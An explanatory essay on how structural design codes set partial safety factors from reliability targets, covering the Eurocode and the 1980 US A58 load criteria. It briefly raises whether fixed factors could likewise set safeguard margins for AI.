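# Partial safety factors in structural design codes, and whether fixed factors could set safeguard margins for AI

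## Loads, resistances and the reliability index

A structural design code is a set of rules for deciding how strong a building or bridge has to be. Most structures are large and one of a kind, so engineers can seldom rely on testing. Instead, they calculate the loads a structure will carry and compare them with the strength of its parts. They know neither exactly. Snow varies from winter to winter and steel from batch to batch, and the theory that turns a load into a stress is approximate. Codes therefore require a margin, which most modern codes set through partial safety factors. These are fixed numbers chosen by a committee. The designer looks them up and uses them to raise the loads and lower the strengths before comparing the two.

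AI developers now have a comparable problem. Tests measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and someone must decide how much margin between the two is enough. Whether fixed factors could set that margin depends on what the factors in building codes are based on.

### The single safety factor

Until the 1960s, the codes used one factor for everything. Designers calculated the stresses under the expected loads and kept them below a fixed fraction of the stress at which the material would fail. NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a short history by the engineer Bruce Ellingwood, gives the example of stresses held below 60% of yield, the point at which metal starts to deform permanently. This limit gives a safety factor of 5/3. Ellingwood writes that no one knew the risk of failure for such a structure, and that 5/3 was a value judgement by the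 people who wrote the standard. The method worked well enough while building technology changed slowly and committees had time to learn from collapses.

Each material had its own fraction. The US National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, listed several in its 1980 report *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*. Designers could stress many steel beams to 66% of yield, but timber only to 20 or 25% of the strength of small, flawless specimens. The fractions reflected the profession's sense of how variable each material was. In *Load Factor Design of Steel Buildings* (1972), the steel researcher Galambos complained that such factors seem to imply absolute safety, when they are only a judgement about what is safe most of the time.

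Structures designed with the same factor can also have very different chances of failure. The Bureau's report compares two concrete roofs designed for the same snow with the same allowable stresses. One is a heavy beam and slab, and the other is a much lighter folded plate. Engineers can estimate the weight of concrete much more accurately than the weight of future snow. Concrete makes up most of the load on the heavy roof, so that roof is less likely to fail.

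In another of the report's examples, a 20% increase in wind load uses up a safety factor of 2. The structure's own weight compresses its base by 400 pounds per square inch, while the wind pulls up on one edge with a tension of 500. The net tension is 100, half of the material's tensile strength of 200, so the nominal safety factor is 2. If the wind load rises by 20%, its tension becomes 600 and the net tension becomes 200, which is the material's limit. The margin is this small because the designer applied the factor to a small difference between two large numbers. The report cites work that attributes the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England to this cause.

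### Load effect, resistance and limit state

The newer method compares the load effect with the resistance but treats each separately. The load effect is the force or stress that loads (called "actions" in European texts) produce in a member, such as the compression in a column or the bending in a beam. The resistance is the load effect that the member can bear before it reaches a limit state, a condition beyond which the structure no longer meets a stated requirement.

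CEN's *Eurocode* (2002), the European standard EN 1990, sets out the basis for all the other Eurocodes. It separates ultimate limit states, which involve collapse or similar failure, from serviceability limit states, which involve problems such as sagging, cracking and vibration. A floor that bounces unpleasantly has reached a serviceability limit state but may be in no danger of collapse. A member can also have more than one ultimate limit state. For example, a steel tie may yield along its length or fracture where bolt holes have reduced its section, and the designer has to check both. A second generation of Eurocodes is now appearing, but the first stays available until its withdrawal across Europe on 30 March 2028, according to Ireland's standards body, NSAI (2026).

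Engineers compare the scatter of quantities as different as wind load and steel strength using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. *Load and Resistance Factor Design* (Galambos, 1981) gives 0.10 for a building's own weight, 0.25 for the greatest load from people and furniture over its life, and 0.37 for the greatest wind load. For the strength of a common type of steel beam, it gives 0.13, which includes both variation in the steel and error in the model used to predict strength. This figure combines 0.10 for yield stress, 0.05 for the dimensions of the section, and 0.07 for the difference between predicted strength and test results.

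Designers can't use a whole probability distribution in every calculation, so they use a single cautious number called the characteristic value. For a strength, CEN normally uses the 5% fractile, which 95% of specimens would exceed. For wind and snow, it uses the load with a 2% chance of being exceeded in any one year, or about once in 50 years on average. A structure's own weight varies so little that designers can usually use the mean. Where there are too few data to determine these values, the standard allows a nominal value based on experience or physical limits.

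The partial factor then adds a further margin. It multiplies the characteristic load or divides the characteristic strength, and the result is the design value. The member passes if

design resistance ≥ design load effect.

American codes multiply the strength by a resistance factor, usually below 1, whereas European codes divide it by a factor above 1. The US concrete code of the 1970s, for example, required 0.9 times the nominal strength to be at least 1.4 times the effect of the structure's own weight plus 1.7 times the effect of the occupants and their belongings. If these produce bending moments of 100 and 50 kilonewton-metres in a beam, the factored total is 140 + 85 = 225, and the beam needs a nominal strength of 225/0.9 = 250 kilonewton-metres.

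Committees had picked the factors 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 largely by judgement, as the Bureau's report points out. Using several factors is an improvement because it lets a code treat uncertain loads more severely than well-known ones, but nobody could work out a chance of failure from these three numbers or from the single factor 5/3.

### From scatter to a probability

For a chance of failure one needs the distributions. Call the resistance R and the load effect E, and suppose that both follow the normal bell curve and vary independently. The member fails if R − E falls below zero. This difference also follows a bell curve. Its mean is the difference of the two means, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of the two variances. The reliability index, β, is the number of standard deviations between the mean of R − E and zero:

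β = (mean of R − mean of E) / √(variance of R + variance of E)

Suppose a member has a mean resistance of 300 kilonewtons (kN) with a standard deviation of 24 kN, and the load effect on it has a mean of 160 kN with a standard deviation of 28 kN. The expected margin is 140 kN. Its standard deviation is √(24² + 28²) = √1360, or 36.9 kN, so β = 140/36.9 = 3.8. About 0.00007 of the area under a bell curve lies more than 3.8 standard deviations below the mean, so the probability of failure is about 7 in 100,000. This probability applies to the same period as the load figures. If 160 kN is the mean of the largest load in 50 years, then 7 in 100,000 is the chance of failure over 50 years.

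If the standard deviation of the load effect doubles to 56 kN and nothing else changes, the mean resistance is still 1.875 times the mean load effect, but β drops to 2.3 and the probability of failure rises to about 1 in 90. An engineer who looked only at the ratio of the means would not see this change.

CEN gives the correspondence between the two measures as follows.

| Probability of failure | β |
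|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.28 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.32 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.27 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.75 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 5.20 |

Galambos's 1981 paper gives a rule of thumb that each extra unit of β cuts the probability of failure very roughly tenfold. On the normal curve, the probability falls faster than that in the range that matters for buildings, dropping by a factor of about 40 between β = 3 and β = 4.

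The bell curve is itself an assumption, and a consequential one. Analysts more often give strengths a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve that cannot go below zero. Suppose that both quantities in the example are lognormal, with the same means and standard deviations as at first. The Bureau's report has an approximate formula for this case, in which V is the coefficient of variation:

β = ln(mean of R / mean of E) / √(V of R² + V of E²)

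Here V is 24/300 = 0.08 for the resistance and 28/160 = 0.175 for the load effect. The formula gives a reliability index of 0.629/0.192, or about 3.3, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 5 in 10,000. This is about seven times the probability calculated earlier for the same member under the same load.

For this reason engineers call such probabilities notional. The Bureau meant them for comparing designs, not as failure rates. CEN agrees, and adds that the real frequency of failure depends heavily on human error, which the calculation leaves out. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group that publishes a model code for probabilistic design, treats the probabilities as degrees of belief. It considers them at most best estimates of frequencies, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. *Calibrating Partial Factors* (Nadolski, Rózsás and Sýkora, 2019)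 points out that different studies assume different distributions and so recommend different factors, and that their results are comparable only if they start from a standard set of models.

### Who supplies which numbers

A β of 3.8 therefore means little until people have agreed on the distributions behind it. It would be awkward for every designer to negotiate these separately, so the code committee does it for everyone. The committee chooses the target β, the limit states and their equations, and the definitions of the characteristic values, then derives the partial safety factors from them. Ellingwood describes this task as answering "How safe is safe enough?" on behalf of society.

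More than one body can set the factors. In the scheme the Bureau proposed in 1980, one national committee sets the load factors for all materials, and separate groups for steel, concrete, timber and masonry set their own resistance factors. In Europe, CEN recommends values, and countries can choose their own for some of them. JRC's *Eurocodes What are they* (2022), a leaflet from the European Commission's research centre, explains that these national choices allow for differences in climate and ways of life, and for the different levels of protection that countries want.

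The designer supplies the building's geometry, its intended use, the grade of steel or concrete, and any site data the code permits, such as the ground conditions or the snow zone. Designers are free to make a beam deeper or choose a stronger steel, but they can't lower a load factor because they think it is too high for a particular client.

Data on material strengths come from producers and laboratories. CEN requires standardised tests under specified conditions, and a conversion factor where a laboratory specimen behaves differently from the same material in the structure.

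Someone must also check the design, and CEN's guidance calls for a more independent checker where a collapse would have worse consequences. The designer of a greenhouse may check their own work. For an office building, a different person in the organisation should check the design, and for a grandstand or concert hall, a separate organisation should. The factors also depend on qualified designers, competent builders, adequate supervision, maintenance, and an owner who uses the building as the design assumed. They do not cover, for example, an owner who fills an office floor with archive shelving.

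This division of work makes a code a standardized risk model. The committee deals with the probabilities once, for a whole class of structures, and the designer only multiplies, adds and compares. The National Bureau of Standards wrote that the designer "is never required to consider probabilities per se". Two engineers who start from the same drawings, site and method of analysis should arrive at the same required strength, and a checker can repeat the calculation without assessing the risk. This description fits the first Eurocodes slightly less well because, by CEN's account, their committees fitted most of the factors to long building experience and brought in probabilistic methods mainly for later development.

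The partial factor format is the least detailed of three levels of analysis that Köhler (2020) describes in *Calibration*, a set of lecture notes on how committees choose factors. The next level is reliability analysis of the individual structure, and the highest is a full decision analysis, which weighs the consequences of failure and the cost of preventing it. Engineers use these more detailed methods to calibrate the factors. The factors are coarse, so one set can serve many buildings but suits none of them exactly. The designer checks one failure mode at a time, and the format does not account for how one failure may set off another. CEN asks the designer for additional expert consideration of unusual forms of construction. It also lets designers work directly with probabilities instead of the factors, on conditions that the relevant authority may set.

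## The Eurocode: one set of factors for one target reliability

CEN's target for an ordinary building is a reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years, which corresponds to a calculated failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. This target applies to one member failing in one way, such as a beam failing in bending. Formichi (2025), who chairs the CEN subcommittee responsible for EN 1990, calls it the "central" reference value in *The Second Generation Eurocodes*. CEN's 2002 standard also recommends minimum values for buildings whose collapse would have less or more serious consequences, and gives each value for both one year and 50 years.

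| Consequences of failure | Example | β over 50 years | β for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Greenhouse | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Ordinary | Office building | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| High | Grandstand | 4.3 | 5.2 |

The one-year values are higher because a structure has less chance of failing in one year than in 50. If each year's risk is independent of the others, the chance of surviving 50 years is the chance of surviving one year raised to the power of 50. A β of 4.7 allows a failure probability of 1.3 in a million per year. Over 50 years this adds up to about 6.5 in 100,000, which corresponds to the 50-year β of 3.8. The other two rows match less exactly, since the same arithmetic turns 5.2 into 4.4 and 4.2 into 3.2.

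The years are not really independent, since a beam that was weak when installed stays weak. Failures therefore concentrate in the weak members, and the risk over 50 years is less than 50 times the risk in one year. A member can thus meet the 50-year target but miss the stricter one-year target. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* reports yearly reliabilities for a large set of design situations and finds CEN's one-year requirement conservative.

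JCSS's *Target Reliability* gives a one-year β of 4.2 for the usual case, which allows about ten times CEN's yearly probability of failure. JCSS derived its values from costs and benefits, and they depend on both the consequences of failure and the cost of extra safety. For moderate consequences, the target is 3.3 where extra safety is expensive and 4.4 where it is cheap. CEN also says that reliability should depend on considerations such as the cost of reducing risk, public aversion to failure and how a structure fails. But Köhler points out that in the first generation of Eurocodes, only the consequences of failure changed the target.

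### Splitting β between strength and load

To check a member directly against β = 3.8, a designer would need the distributions of both its strength and its load. The design-value method turns the target into one requirement for the strength and another for the load. Köhler derives it from the definition of β. If R and E are independent and follow the bell curve, the member meets the target when

mean of R − mean of E ≥ β √(σR² + σE²)

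where σR and σE are the standard deviations. The square root mixes the two. To separate them, the method introduces two sensitivity factors:

αR = σR / √(σR² + σE²)

αE = σE / √(σR² + σE²)

The square root equals αR σR + αE σE, so the condition becomes

mean of R − αR β σR ≥ mean of E + αE β σE

The left side is the design resistance and the right side is the design load effect.

The member in the earlier example had means of 300 kN for resistance and 160 kN for load effect, standard deviations of 24 and 28 kN (36.9 kN combined), and a β of 3.8. Its sensitivity factors are 24/36.9 = 0.65 for resistance and 28/36.9 = 0.76 for load. The two design values are then

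300 − 0.65 × 3.8 × 24 = 241 kN

160 + 0.76 × 3.8 × 28 = 241 kN

They meet because the member has exactly the reliability required. The method divides the 140 kN between the means in proportion to the variances, with 59 kN going to the strength and 81 kN to the load, which is more uncertain. The member could fail in many ways, for example with normal strength under a very high load, or with very low strength under a normal load. The most likely combination to cause failure is the meeting point, where strength and load both equal 241 kN. This strength is about 2.5 standard deviations below its mean, and the load is about 2.9 above its own.

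Each sensitivity factor contains both standard deviations, so a steel committee could not work on the left side of the formula independently of a wind committee working on the right. Suppose the standard deviation of the load effect doubles to 56 kN, and the designer enlarges the member until β is 3.8 again. If the strength keeps its coefficient of variation of 0.08, the member now needs a mean resistance of 406 kN. The sensitivity factors become 0.50 for resistance and 0.87 for load, and the design values meet at 344 kN. Although the material is the same, the greater variability of the load has raised the design resistance from 80% of the mean to 85%.

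Köhler shows the same difficulty with a rod in tension. The coefficient of variation is 0.10 for the material and 0.34 for the load, and the designer wants the cross-section that gives β = 3.8. A bigger section has a bigger standard deviation of resistance, so the sensitivity factors depend on the area the designer is trying to find. Köhler solves for the area and the sensitivity factors together and gets factors of 0.615 and 0.788. By then, the designer has done the whole reliability analysis and doesn't need separate design values.

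### Fixed sensitivity factors

CEN avoids this circularity by fixing the sensitivity factors at 0.8 for resistance and 0.7 for load, whatever the design. With β = 3.8, the design resistance is then 0.8 × 3.8 = 3.04 standard deviations below the mean resistance, and the design load effect is 0.7 × 3.8 = 2.66 standard deviations above the mean load effect. About 1 member in 850 would be weaker than the design resistance, and the load effect has about a 1 in 260 chance of exceeding its design value in 50 years. The same rule works for distributions other than the bell curve if the design values keep these probabilities.

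The squares of a true pair of sensitivity factors add up to 1, but the squares of 0.8 and 0.7 add up to 1.13. The excess provides a reserve for designs whose true factors are different. With 0.8 and 0.7, the design resistance of the 300 kN member falls to 227 kN and the design load effect to 234 kN, so the member narrowly fails a check that it passed with the true factors. To pass with the fixed factors, it needs a mean strength of 310 kN, about 3% more, which gives it a β of 4.0.

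The reserve has limits. For two bell curves, fixed factors deliver at least the target whenever

0.8 αR + 0.7 αE ≥ 1

where αR and αE are the true values. This holds when the standard deviation of the load effect is between about 0.4 and 1.8 times that of the resistance. Köhler's limits are a little wider, at 0.956 for αR and 0.9 for αE, but a member at either of them would by this inequality have a β of about 3.7. CEN's 2002 standard permits the fixed factors over a far wider range, with the ratio of standard deviations anywhere from 0.16 to 7.6. At the upper end, where nearly all the uncertainty is in the load, β would be only about 3.0. Where one quantity dominates the problem, Köhler gives it a sensitivity factor of 1.

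Fixed factors let committees work separately. The partial factor for a material is its characteristic strength divided by its design strength. For the member in the example, the 5% fractile is 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so

partial factor = (1 − 1.645 × 0.08) / (1 − 3.04 × 0.08) = 1.15

The only data in this calculation is the material's coefficient of variation. If the committee took the mean load as the characteristic value, the load factor would be 1 + 2.66 × 0.175 = 1.47. A designer who used both factors would get the same 310 kN.

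Many other sets of factors would give the same member, because a higher factor on load can offset a lower one on strength. In Köhler's example of a six-metre beam with a target β of 4.2, factors of 1.05 on strength, 1.34 on permanent load and 1.44 on variable load produce the same beam as factors of 1.18, 1.10 and 1.31. A reader can therefore tell little about how safe a code is from a single partial factor without knowing the other factors and the definitions of the characteristic values.

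### A steel tie

A steel tie in an ordinary building carries a permanent load of 100 kN, from the weight of the structure and its finishes, and an imposed load of 60 kN, from people and furniture. Both are characteristic values. CEN's recommended partial factors are 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable ones, so the design load effect is

1.35 × 100 + 1.5 × 60 = 225 kN

The characteristic yield strength of the steel is 355 N/mm² and its partial factor is 1.0. The tie needs a cross-section of at least

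225,000 / 355 = 634 mm²

and a flat bar measuring 65 by 10 millimetres would do. JRC's *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024) is the source for the claim that designs with these two load factors meet β = 3.8 on average.

Without any factors, the tie would need 451 mm², so the overall margin is about 1.41. The margin depends on the mix of loads. If 60 kN were permanent and 100 kN imposed, the total would still be 160 kN, but the design load effect would be 231 kN and the required area 651 mm². The older allowable-stress method would make both ties the same size. Taras (2021) gives safety factors of 1.5 to 1.7 on yield for steel rules of about 1970, which would require 676 to 766 mm² for either tie.

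If the tie has bolt holes, the designer must also check that it will not fracture there. This check uses the steel's ultimate strength instead of its yield strength, and Taras gives a partial factor of 1.25 for it.

Sometimes part of a load makes a structure safer. If a beam spans between two supports and continues past one of them by 0.6 of the span, the weight of the overhang reduces the bending in the middle of the span. CEN normally lets the designer treat the beam's whole weight as coming from a single source and multiply all of it by 1.35. The designer can instead use 1.35 on the span, where the weight increases the bending, and 1.0 on the overhang, where it reduces it. In Formichi's worked example, the separate factors raise the design bending moment in the span by about two-thirds. He warns that the single-source rule needs engineering judgement because it gives unsafe results in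 some cases. CEN does not allow the rule for checks against overturning or uplift.

### Why steel gets 1.0 and concrete 1.5

Structural steel has a margin even with a partial factor of 1.0, because most of the margin is in its characteristic strength. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) lists the factors in the existing Eurocodes along with the statistics for each material. For most materials, the characteristic strength is the 5% fractile. For structural steel, it is a nominal value that the product standards set much lower, at about the 0.01% fractile, so only about 1 specimen in 10,000 would be weaker.

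The table below gives their figures for some common materials. The last column shows the result of applying the design-value method, with β = 3.8 and a sensitivity factor of 0.8, to their statistics for strength and for error in the formulas that predict resistance.

| Material | Coefficient of variation of strength | Characteristic strength / mean | Code's partial factor | Factor from design-value method |
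|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural steel, in bending | 0.05 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Reinforcing steel, in a concrete beam | 0.045 | 0.93 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| Concrete, in compression | 0.10 | 0.84 | 1.5 | 1.49 |
| Aluminium, in bending | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| Glued laminated timber, in bending | 0.15 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.36 |
| Solid timber, in bending | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.3 | 1.42 |
| Masonry | 0.16 | 0.76 | 1.5 | 1.39 |

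For reinforcing steel, concrete and aluminium, the calculated factors are almost the same as the code's, which is good agreement considering that committees fitted most of the original factors to experience. But the code's factors for timber are lower than the calculated ones, and its factor for masonry is higher.

Concrete has a higher factor than timber even though its strength varies half as much. One reason is that timber's characteristic value is already further below the mean. Another is that the formula for concrete in compression predicts resistance less accurately. Köhler and colleagues give the error of this formula a coefficient of variation of 0.14, compared with 0.10 for timber in bending. They also assume that the concrete formula overestimates resistance by about 3% on average. Real steel beams, however, are about 15% stronger than their formula predicts, which is why the calculated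 factor for steel is below 1. The 15% comes from bending and may not apply to a tie. Without it, the factor would be 1.03.

The factor of 1.5 therefore covers more than the variation between batches of concrete. A producer with unusually consistent concrete has reduced only one part of the uncertainty, which matters when a designer cites good test results to request a lower factor.

### Consequence classes

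The target reliability changes with the consequences of failure, so the factors have to change too. CEN does this with a multiplier called the consequence factor, kF. Burlon's *2nde Generation of Eurocode 7* gives the load factors in the second generation's main table as 1.35 kF and 1.5 kF. The multiplier applies only to loads that make failure more likely, so a load that helps the structure keeps its factor of 1.0.

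In its 2002 standard, CEN suggested multipliers of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for low, ordinary and high consequences of failure, but countries can depart from these. Danish Standards' *DS/EN 1990 DK NA:2021* (2021), Denmark's supplement to the first-generation standard, uses 1.1 for high consequences but 1.0 for low ones, so the factor is not reduced for structures such as greenhouses. Bygningsreglementet's *DS/EN 1990 DK NA:2024* (2024), a later edition from the Danish building regulations, keeps the same values.

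If the steel tie holds up a grandstand roof and the multiplier is 1.1, its design load effect becomes 247.5 kN and the required area rises from 634 to about 697 mm². The same 10% increase in strength, with the same relative scatter, raises the 300 kN member's β from 3.8 to 4.4 and cuts its probability of failure from about 70 in a million to 5 in a million. The target for high consequences is 4.3, so a multiplier of 1.1 is about right in this example. Making the member 10% weaker lowers β to 3.1, slightly below the target of 3.3 for low consequences.

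The first generation of Eurocodes had three consequence classes, CC1 to CC3, and the second adds one at each end. CC0 is for the lowest consequences, and designers may use other rules for it instead of the Eurocodes. Formichi's slides link this class to parts such as partitions, suspended ceilings and wall cladding. CC4 is for consequences greater than in CC3. A building's class need not apply to every part of it. Köhler notes that the 2002 standard accounts for how much each failure mode matters, so two failure modes in one structure may belong in different classes.

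For foundations and other work in the ground, the consequence class also helps determine how much checking the design needs. Franzén and Batali's *2nd Generation of Eurocode 7* describes a separate class for the complexity of the ground, which engineers combine with the consequence class to get a geotechnical category. A higher category calls for more site investigation, checking and supervision. These measures deal with mistakes and bad information, which partial factors handle poorly.

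### What each country decides

The numbers 3.8, 1.35 and 1.5 are recommendations. Formichi writes in his slides that national authorities are responsible for the target, and Burlon writes that each country also sets the values of the partial factors. Each country publishes its choices, which CEN calls nationally determined parameters, in a National Annex. BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026), the British edition of EN 1990-1, lists more than a hundred choices left to each country, including the level of reliability, the partial factors and the formula for combining loads. Each country also decides whether to use the annex on reliability analysis and calibration. If a country makes no choice, CEN's default applies. If there is no default either, the relevant authority can set the value, or the parties can agree on one for the project.

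A country may choose its factors for reasons other than its attitude to risk. For soil and rock, Burlon explains that national factors also reflect local practice, including how engineers investigate the ground. A low factor may be reasonable if engineers habitually choose cautious soil strengths, but dangerous otherwise. A country that copied its neighbour's factors without its practice could therefore end up with a different level of safety.

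JRC has calculated β for members designed with different countries' choices. For a typical mixture of loads, the results run from 2.9, for a composite steel and concrete slab in Latvia, to 6.8, for a masonry wall in the United Kingdom. These correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 500 and 1 in 200 billion. The difference is weak evidence about whether Latvia is less safe than Britain, because it compares a slab with a wall and depends on assumptions about very rare events. JRC considers the general level of reliability good, and notes that a whole structure is usually more reliable than any one member. But the range is much wider than the gap between CEN's targets for a greenhouse and a grandstand, so the Eurocodes' common method of calculation has only partly produced a common level of safety.

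### The second generation in late 2026

CEN approved the new EN 1990 in January 2023, and in December 2025 it approved an amendment that added rules for towers, silos, structures that support cranes, and coastal structures. The amended text is EN 1990-1, for new structures, and EN 1990-2 covers the assessment of existing ones. CEN made both available on 18 March 2026, according to a list from LNEC, Portugal's national civil engineering laboratory. National standards bodies have until 30 September 2027 to publish them.

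The two generations coexist until the first is withdrawn in March 2028. Until then, the first applies in the United Kingdom unless otherwise specified by the relevant authority or for a particular project. Designers may mix the two, but BSI tells them to do so only if they are satisfied that the result is at least as reliable as the first-generation minimum. This condition is necessary because the factors work as a set, and a load factor from one generation and a characteristic value from the other may each be correct but together leave too small a margin.

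The load factors for ordinary buildings are still 1.35 and 1.5. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) describes the discussion of target reliability and load factors for the second generation of Eurocodes as ongoing.

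## The United States standard of 1980: deriving factors from accepted buildings

The United States had no official target reliability in the 1970s. Four engineers wrote the country's first probability-based load rules, and they calculated a target from ordinary buildings of the time, reasoning that the profession already accepted those buildings as safe.

By the late 1970s, several committees for different materials were working on probability-based rules, and NIST's history describes the danger that each would write its own load requirements. Work on the 1980 standard began in response. Concrete designers multiplied dead load (the structure's own weight and fixed equipment) by 1.4 and live load (people and movable contents) by 1.7, while the rules for plastic design in steel used 1.7 for both. A designer who put concrete floors on a steel frame had to apply two sets of factors to the same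 loads.

A58, a national standard, covered only loads, and the Bureau ran its secretariat. In 1978 Ellingwood agreed to lead the work there. Three others joined him for the summer of 1979: Galambos for steel, James MacGregor for concrete, and Allin Cornell, who had proposed one of the first probability-based codes a decade earlier. They spent a day taking advice from the trade bodies for steel, concrete, aluminium, timber and brick. Their report, Special Publication 577, came out in June 1980.

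### One inequality, two owners

The report's basic check is

φ Rn ≥ γD Dn + γL Ln + …

Rn is the nominal strength, φ is the resistance factor, and the γs are the load factors. Dn and Ln are the effects of the nominal dead and live loads, and further terms cover snow, wind and earthquake. Engineers call the method load and resistance factor design.

A58 sets the right-hand side for all materials, and the material committees set the left. The load factors that suit steel best differ from those that suit masonry best, so common factors fit neither exactly. The National Bureau of Standards accepted this because separate factors would cause confusion in design offices. A steel committee that wants a higher β can still get it by lowering φ, without having to debate how variable snow loads are.

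### Measuring the buildings that existed

To calculate β for existing designs, the team needed the mean and scatter of every load and strength. For the loads they settled on these values:

| Load | Mean / nominal value | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| Live, 50-year maximum | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Roof snow, 50-year maximum | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Wind, 50-year maximum | 0.78 | 0.37 |

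These numbers are a mix of measurement and opinion. The team set the mean dead load 5% above nominal because many professionals felt that designers underestimate it. For live load, studies based on office surveys gave a coefficient of variation of about 0.15. The team combined this with an estimate of 0.20 for error in the model that turns a survey into a 50-year maximum, and that estimate accounts for more than half of the final variance. The wind figures combine data from seven weather stations, and the snow figures combine data from eight.

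They then calculated β for members that just met the codes of 1979. Typical results were:

| Member | Main loads | β |
|---|---|---|
| Brick wall in compression, inspected work | Dead + live | 7.4 |
| The same wall, uninspected | Dead + live | 4.7 |
| Factory-made prestressed concrete beam | Dead + live | 3.6 |
| Concrete column with ties | Dead + live | 3.4 |
| Reinforced concrete beam in bending | Dead + live | 2.8 |
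| Steel beam | Dead + live | 2.5 |
| Concrete beam in shear, minimum reinforcement | Dead + live | 2.0 |
| Steel beam, Boston | Dead + live + earthquake | 2.0 |
| Steel beam, Los Angeles | Dead + live + earthquake | 1.5 |

For members that mainly resist wind, β came out near 2. The brick wall's calculated failure probability of about 1 in 15 trillion should not be taken literally. It reflects tests in which such walls carried five or six times their nominal strength.

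From this spread the team picked one representative value for each kind of load:

| Load combination | Target β | Equivalent failure probability in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Dead + live, or dead + snow | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| Dead + live + wind | 2.5 | 1 in 160 |
| Wind or earthquake acting against dead load | 2.0 | 1 in 44 |
| Dead + live + earthquake | 1.75 | 1 in 25 |

The low targets for wind and earthquake come from the old codes, which allowed a third more stress when these loads acted. The team did not claim that 1 in 25 members would fail, because the calculation ignores the cladding and neighbouring members that help carry the load in a real building. Structures did not seem to be performing badly, so the team kept the old values.

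They were open about the discomfort, however, and described four possible responses. Engineers could show that the wind and earthquake calculations were pessimistic, show that members under gravity loads were stronger than necessary, explain why a lower level of safety was right for wind and earthquake, or raise the factors. The Bureau's report says there are arguments for and against each, and leaves the choice to a debate across the profession.

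### Choosing 1.2 and 1.6

For any particular mix of loads, a reliability analysis gives the nominal strength that a member needs to reach the target exactly. Fixed factors give a somewhat different strength. The team looked for the factors that minimised

Σ pi × (exact strength − strength from fixed factors)²

where pi is the weight given to each mix. For steel floors, mixes in which the live load is between one and two times the dead load received 80% of the weight. These weights were estimates and not counts of real buildings, but the answer depended more on the range of mixes than on the weights within it. Because the formula squares the difference, it penalises a member that is too strong as heavily as one that is too weak by the same amount.

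The best factor for dead load was about 1.1, but the team used 1.2 because they doubted that the profession would accept a factor that low. With 1.2 fixed, the best live-load factor was 2.10 for steel beams (φ = 0.96) and 1.83 for concrete beams with the stronger of two grades of reinforcement (φ = 0.87). The best snow-load factor for steel beams was 2.32. But the team wanted a single factor for live load and snow, and a φ of roughly 0.80 to 0.85 for bending in both materials, to leave committees room to adjust φ later. Load factors of 1.6 and 1.7 both met these conditions, and the team chose 1.6.

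When the live load factor drops from 2.10 to 1.6, the best φ for the steel beam also drops, from 0.96 to 0.78, which counteracts the change. If the live load is 1.5 times the dead load, the optimum pair requires a strength of (1.2 + 2.10 × 1.5)/0.96 = 4.53 times the dead load effect, and the simplified pair requires (1.2 + 1.6 × 1.5)/0.78 = 4.62 times, or 2% more. If the live load is only half the dead load, the simplified pair requires 9% more.

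The main combinations, with S for snow and W for wind, were

- 1.2D + 1.6L
- 1.2D + 1.6S + (0.5L or 0.8W)
- 1.2D + 1.3W + 0.5L
- 0.9D − 1.3W

Each of the first three sets one variable load at its 50-year maximum and any others at a more ordinary level, because the peaks are unlikely to coincide. The last covers wind that acts against the structure's weight. In the earlier example, the structure's weight compressed its base while the wind pulled up on one edge. The new check gives 0.9 × 400 − 1.3 × 500 = −290 pounds per square inch. This tension exceeds the material's strength of 200, so the designer has to redesign the structure.

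### A steel floor beam before and after

Galambos's 1981 paper gives the formulas for checking what the change did to a simply supported steel beam. Suppose that the dead load and the full live load each produce a bending moment of 100 kilonewton-metres (kNm), and that the beam supports 200 square feet of floor. The old load standard reduced the live load slightly, to 84, since people rarely crowd a whole floor at once. With the single factor of 1.7, the beam needed a nominal strength of

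1.7 × (100 + 84) = 313 kNm

Real beams of this kind average 1.07 times their nominal strength, or 335 kNm, with a coefficient of variation of 0.13. The mean load effect is 1.05 × 100 + 100 = 205 kNm, with a coefficient of variation of 0.132. The lognormal formula then gives

β = ln(335/205) / √(0.13² + 0.132²) = 2.6

The new standard makes no reduction for so small an area. With the proposed φ of 0.85, the beam needs

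(1.2 × 100 + 1.6 × 100) / 0.85 = 329 kNm

It becomes 5% stronger, and β rises to 2.9.

By contrast, a beam that supports 1,000 square feet becomes 4% weaker. The old rules reduced its live-load moment to 54 kNm and required a strength of 262 kNm. The new rules reduce the live-load moment to 58.5 kNm and require a strength of 251 kNm, so β falls from 3.2 to 2.9. Nobody had chosen the old difference in reliability between the two beams, and the new rules remove it. In the Bureau's own sample of steel beams, which includes snow and wind, the range of β narrowed from 2.1–3.1 to 2.5–3.0.

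The material committees then had to choose φ. For the steel beam with equal live and dead loads, the Bureau calculated that a φ of 0.80 gives a β of 3.1, 0.85 gives 2.8, and 0.90 gives 2.5. Galambos listed tentative values of 0.85 for beams, 0.75 for the most common columns, and 0.65 for bolts in shear. The value for bolts is deliberately low because steel designers had traditionally made connections safer than the members they join, with a β of about 4.

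The A58 standard adopted the load factors in 1982. Three years later it became ASCE 7, the load standard of the American Society of Civil Engineers. The steel specification adopted them in 1986. Around 2000, Ellingwood reported that the load criteria had stayed essentially unchanged.

### Does acceptance justify the target?

The derivation depends on the inference that, because engineers and the public accepted the buildings of the 1970s, the average β of those buildings is acceptable for new ones. The Bureau supports this inference with "general professional agreement" that ordinary designs were satisfactory, and with the view that codes should change cautiously.

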